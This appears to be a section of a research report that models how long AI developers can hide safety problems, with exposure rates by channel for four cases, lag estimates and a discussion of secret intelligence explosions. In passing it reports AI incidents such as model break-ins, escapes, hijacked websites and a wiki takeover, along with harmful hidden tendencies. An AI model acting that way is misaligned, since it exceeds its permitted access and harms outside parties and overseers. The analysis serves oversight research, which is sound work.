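### Why not use the known AI incidents?

Most of the AI incidents that became public in 2025 and 2026 did so within months, but this doesn't establish that the rates are much higher, because known incidents have the same selection bias as detected frauds. Suppose that developers' secrets come out at a rate of 0.25 a year, which gives a median of 2.8 years, and that an observer follows each one for its first year. About 22% come out in that time, after a median of 5.6 months. An observer who saw only those would conclude that secrets last about half a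 year, even though 78% were still hidden.

Developers also published several of the known incidents voluntarily, which reveals little about the problems they want to hide.

### Rates for the four cases

The rates below are illustrative judgements, not measurements. Each is the yearly rate at which a channel would make public a problem that the developer's leaders know about and want to hide, so voluntary confessions do not count. The low and high figures are plausible averages for that kind of problem, and individual cases could come to light faster or slower. Leaks to reporters count under employees, so the row for journalists, lawsuits and investors covers only problems discovered in other ways. The shares are calculated from the middle rates.

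Case 1: a harmful tendency in a released model

| Channel | Low | Middle | High | Share | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users and independent researchers | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 67% | They caught obvious behaviours within days but seldom find ones with a narrow trigger |
| Outside evaluators | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 17% | UK government testers published Claude's misbehaviour, but evaluators have little time per model |
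| Employees | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 8% | None has yet leaked a specific hidden behaviour, though outsiders could easily confirm one |
| Outside companies | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 5% | They learn of a tendency only if it affects them |
| Journalists, lawsuits and investors | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 3% | OpenAI admitted a weakness in long conversations on the day the Raine family sued |
| Regulators | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0% | State laws do not treat a tendency found in testing as an incident |

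Case 2: the same tendency in a model used only inside the company

| Channel | Low | Middle | High | Share | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 50% | Few people see the evidence, and a leak could identify them |
| Outside evaluators | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 30% | METR has wide access at Anthropic, but Anthropic can redact its findings |
| Outside companies | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 10% | They learn something only if the model gets out |
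| Journalists, lawsuits and investors | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 10% | Hardly anyone except staff could confirm the story |
| Regulators | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0% | California keeps the summaries of internal risk confidential |
| Users and independent researchers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% | They cannot use the model |

Case 3: an incident that reached an outside party

| Channel | Low | Middle | High | Share | Main reason |
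|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside companies | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 50% | One victim in nine raised the alarm itself |
| Users and independent researchers | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 19% | Researchers discovered the takeover of the German wiki |
| Employees | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 13% | Insiders have described escapes and hijacked websites to reporters |
| Journalists, lawsuits and investors | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 10% | A newspaper revealed the Gemini break-ins after about seven weeks |
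| Outside evaluators | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 6% | Anthropic found its fourth break-in while collecting transcripts for METR |
| Regulators | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 3% | California did not require a report even on the Hugging Face breach |

Case 4: an incident or a broken commitment that stayed inside

| Channel | Low | Middle | High | Share | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 53% | They have exposed contracts, weak safeguards and a security breach |
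| Outside evaluators | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 27% | A few could find the evidence, but most have a narrow task |
| Journalists, lawsuits and investors | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 13% | Musk's lawsuit confirmed a skipped review that was already public |
| Regulators | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 7% | California appears to have announced no penalty under SB 53 |
| Outside companies | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% | Nothing reaches their systems |
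| Users and independent researchers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% | They have nothing to test |

Two of these numbers matter more than the rest. One is the middle rate of 0.40 a year for outside companies in case 3. The nine break-ins that came to light in summer 2026 went unnoticed for very roughly two years in total, and one victim raised the alarm in that time. That suggests a rate of about 0.5 a year, though a single event is compatible with anything from about 0.01 to almost 3. The middle rate is a little below 0.5 because a victim that notices an attack may never learn which developer caused it.

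The other is the rate for employees in cases 2 and 4. Employees accounted for about a sixth of fraud exposures, which gives 0.02 to 0.06 a year on the two benchmarks. The three-year median for ongoing wrongdoing in Beri and Baker's sample implies a higher rate, 0.23 a year. But that sample contains only successful whistleblowers, and its median organisation had about 38,000 employees, far more people than are likely to know about a tendency in an unreleased model. The middle rates, 0.05 for case 2 and 0.08 for case 4, are therefore close to the fraud figures. The rate for case 4 is slightly higher because AI staff have talked about broken processes fairly often.

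### The results

Under the high rates for case 4, for example, employees contribute 0.30 a year, evaluators 0.10, regulators 0.05, and journalists, lawsuits and investors another 0.05, for a total of 0.50. The chance of exposure within a year is then 1 − exp(−0.50), or 39%, and the median lag is 0.69 / 0.50, or 1.4 years. Without employees, the total falls to 0.20, the chance falls to 18%, and the median lag rises to 3.5 years. OpenAI's 2023 security breach reached the press about 15 months after employees learned of it at an all-hands meeting, so the high rates seem about right for an incident with hundreds of witnesses, though most case 4 problems probably have fewer.

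This table gives the result of the middle rates, with the results of the low and high rates in brackets.

| Case | Within 6 months | Within 12 months | Within 24 months | Median lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tendency in a released model | 26% (5% to 75%) | 45% (10% to 94%) | 70% (18% to over 99%) | 1.2 years (3 months to 7 years) |
| 2. Tendency in an internal model | 5% (1% to 18%) | 10% (3% to 33%) | 18% (6% to 55%) | 7 years (1.7 to 23 years) |
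| 3. Incident that reached outsiders | 33% (9% to 82%) | 55% (16% to 97%) | 80% (30% to over 99%) | 10 months (2 months to 4 years) |
| 4. Incident that stayed inside | 7% (2% to 22%) | 14% (5% to 39%) | 26% (10% to 63%) | 4.6 years (1.4 to 14 years) |

The ranges are very wide, partly because they assume that the rates for all channels are low together or high together. The order of the cases is more reliable than the percentages, since it is the same for the low, middle and high rates. The median of seven years in case 2 means that most such problems would stay hidden until long after the developer had replaced the model, but the industry is too young for the figure to be a serious forecast.

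All these figures assume that somebody inside already knows. If nobody does, the delay has two stages. With a noticing rate a and a later exposure rate b, the chance that both stages are over by time t is

P = 1 − (a·exp(−bt) − b·exp(−at)) / (a − b)

Suppose staff notice a problem at a rate of 1.0 a year, which gives a median delay of about eight months. The records of Anthropic's January break-in went unread for roughly that long. With the high exposure rate of 0.50 a year for case 4, the chance that the problem becomes public within a year of starting is then 15%, compared with 39% if staff notice it immediately.

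### Which assumptions change the ranking

The leading channel in each case depends on a few judgements. Each row of this table changes one middle rate and keeps the others fixed.

| Case | Change | Leading channel afterwards | Within 12 months | Median lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The behaviour is too rare for users to spot (0.40 to 0.05) | Evaluators, instead of users | 22% | 2.8 years |
| 2 | The developer admits no evaluators (0.03 to 0) | Employees, as before | 7% | 10 years |
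| 2 | A quarter as many employees know (0.05 to 0.0125) | Evaluators, instead of employees | 6% | 11 years |
| 3 | Victims seldom notice (0.40 to 0.10) | Independent researchers, instead of victims | 39% | 1.4 years |
| 4 | Employees stay quieter (0.08 to 0.03) | Evaluators, instead of employees | 10% | 7 years |
| 4 | More evaluators have wide access (0.04 to 0.10) | Evaluators, instead of employees | 19% | 3.3 years |

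The change in case 1 is the most worrying because a developer is most likely to succeed in hiding behaviour that users seldom encounter. In cases 2 and 4, small changes in the rates can determine whether employees or evaluators come first, but hardly any plausible change puts anyone else first. Regulators would come first in case 4 only if their rate were near the top of its range and the rates for employees and evaluators were both near the bottom of theirs.

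### When channels depend on each other

Adding the rates assumes that the channels are independent, and several are not. At the high rates for case 4, removing employees cut the total from 0.50 to 0.20. But if the journalists, lawyers and regulators in that case rely on employees for tips, those channels disappear too, leaving only the evaluators' 0.10. The chance of exposure within a year is then 10% instead of 18%, and the median lag is about seven years. Evaluators also learn a lot from talking to staff, so even the 10% may be too high. Policies that silence employees could therefore lower the total rate by much more than the employees' own 60% share.

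The simple sum also overstates the chance of exposure if some companies conceal problems much better than others. If half of all case 4 problems come to light at a rate of 0.90 a year and half at 0.10, the average rate is still 0.50, but the chance of exposure within two years falls from 63% to 51%, and within five years from 92% to 69%.

Dependence can also speed up exposure. If a scandal tripled all the middle rates for case 4, as Arthur Andersen's collapse roughly did for the exposure of fraud at its former clients, the chance of exposure within a year would rise from 14% to 36%. A tripling is less likely in case 2, because nothing forces a developer to open its logs.

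### Published estimates of secrecy

Other people's estimates of the delay are much shorter, but they mostly concern how long developers keep new abilities secret, not safety problems. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, guesses that an insider's knowledge is worth about as much to an outside safety researcher as seeing 2.5 months into the future. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos a month after it began using the model internally. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* puts the usual gap between an ability and its announcement at three to nine months.

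These gaps ended because the companies wanted to sell or announce something. A safety problem has no launch date, so the gaps do not contradict a median of several years. If the rates for case 2 had applied to GPT-4 and o1, the chance of both staying secret for their combined 17 months would have been 87% at the middle rate and 57% at the high one. The fact that both stayed secret therefore hardly helps in choosing between the two rates.

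Estimates based on the number of people who know a secret vary widely with how reliable each person is assumed to be. Conjecture, an AI company, calculated for its own secrecy policy that if each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, there is a 74% chance that all of them will keep it. At 95% each, the chance falls to 21%. If the 99% applies to a single year, the 30 people leak at a combined rate of 0.30 a year, the same as the high rate for employees in case 4. The middle rate of 0.08 would require each of them to be about 99.7% reliable, which may be realistic because most people who know about a corporate fraud stay silent.

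*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models how long conspiracies last and concludes that those with 1,000 or more members quickly become untenable. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can mathematics help solve conspiracy theory debates?*, the model allows a hoax to last a century only if it has fewer than 125 collaborators. Even if "last" means only an even chance of staying secret that long, each collaborator would have to leak about 180 times less often than Conjecture's most reliable employees. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* objects that Grimes used only three conspiracies, apparently guessed how many people had taken part, and had no data on unexposed conspiracies. This lack of data creates the same selection bias that affects the AI incidents.

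Several forecasters expect secrecy to increase. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models that can do AI research internal, and 20% expected a public release. Buck thinks competition will shorten the gaps for now, but a company far ahead of its rivals would face less pressure to release its models. AI Futures Project expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for judging whether such a system is safe.

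*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* calls it somewhat unlikely but plausible that a company could hide a period in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Its leaders could replace junior researchers with AI workers, use AI to watch the remaining staff for leaks, and keep likely whistleblowers off the project. A researcher who did speak out might sound like another person exaggerating what AI can do. The essay also lists reasons to doubt that the secret would hold, including visible data centres, foreign spies and the need to keep raising money. The need for money may matter less for a company that has already raised a lot. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, although its commitments to buy computing power come to about $800 billion.

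A secret project of that kind would be an extreme version of case 2. If the number of people with full knowledge fell from 50 to five, and each leaked at the same rate as before, the employees' combined leak rate would fall from 0.05 to 0.005 a year. Unless evaluators had access to the project, the chance of exposure within a year would be about 2%, including the small contributions from journalists and outside companies.
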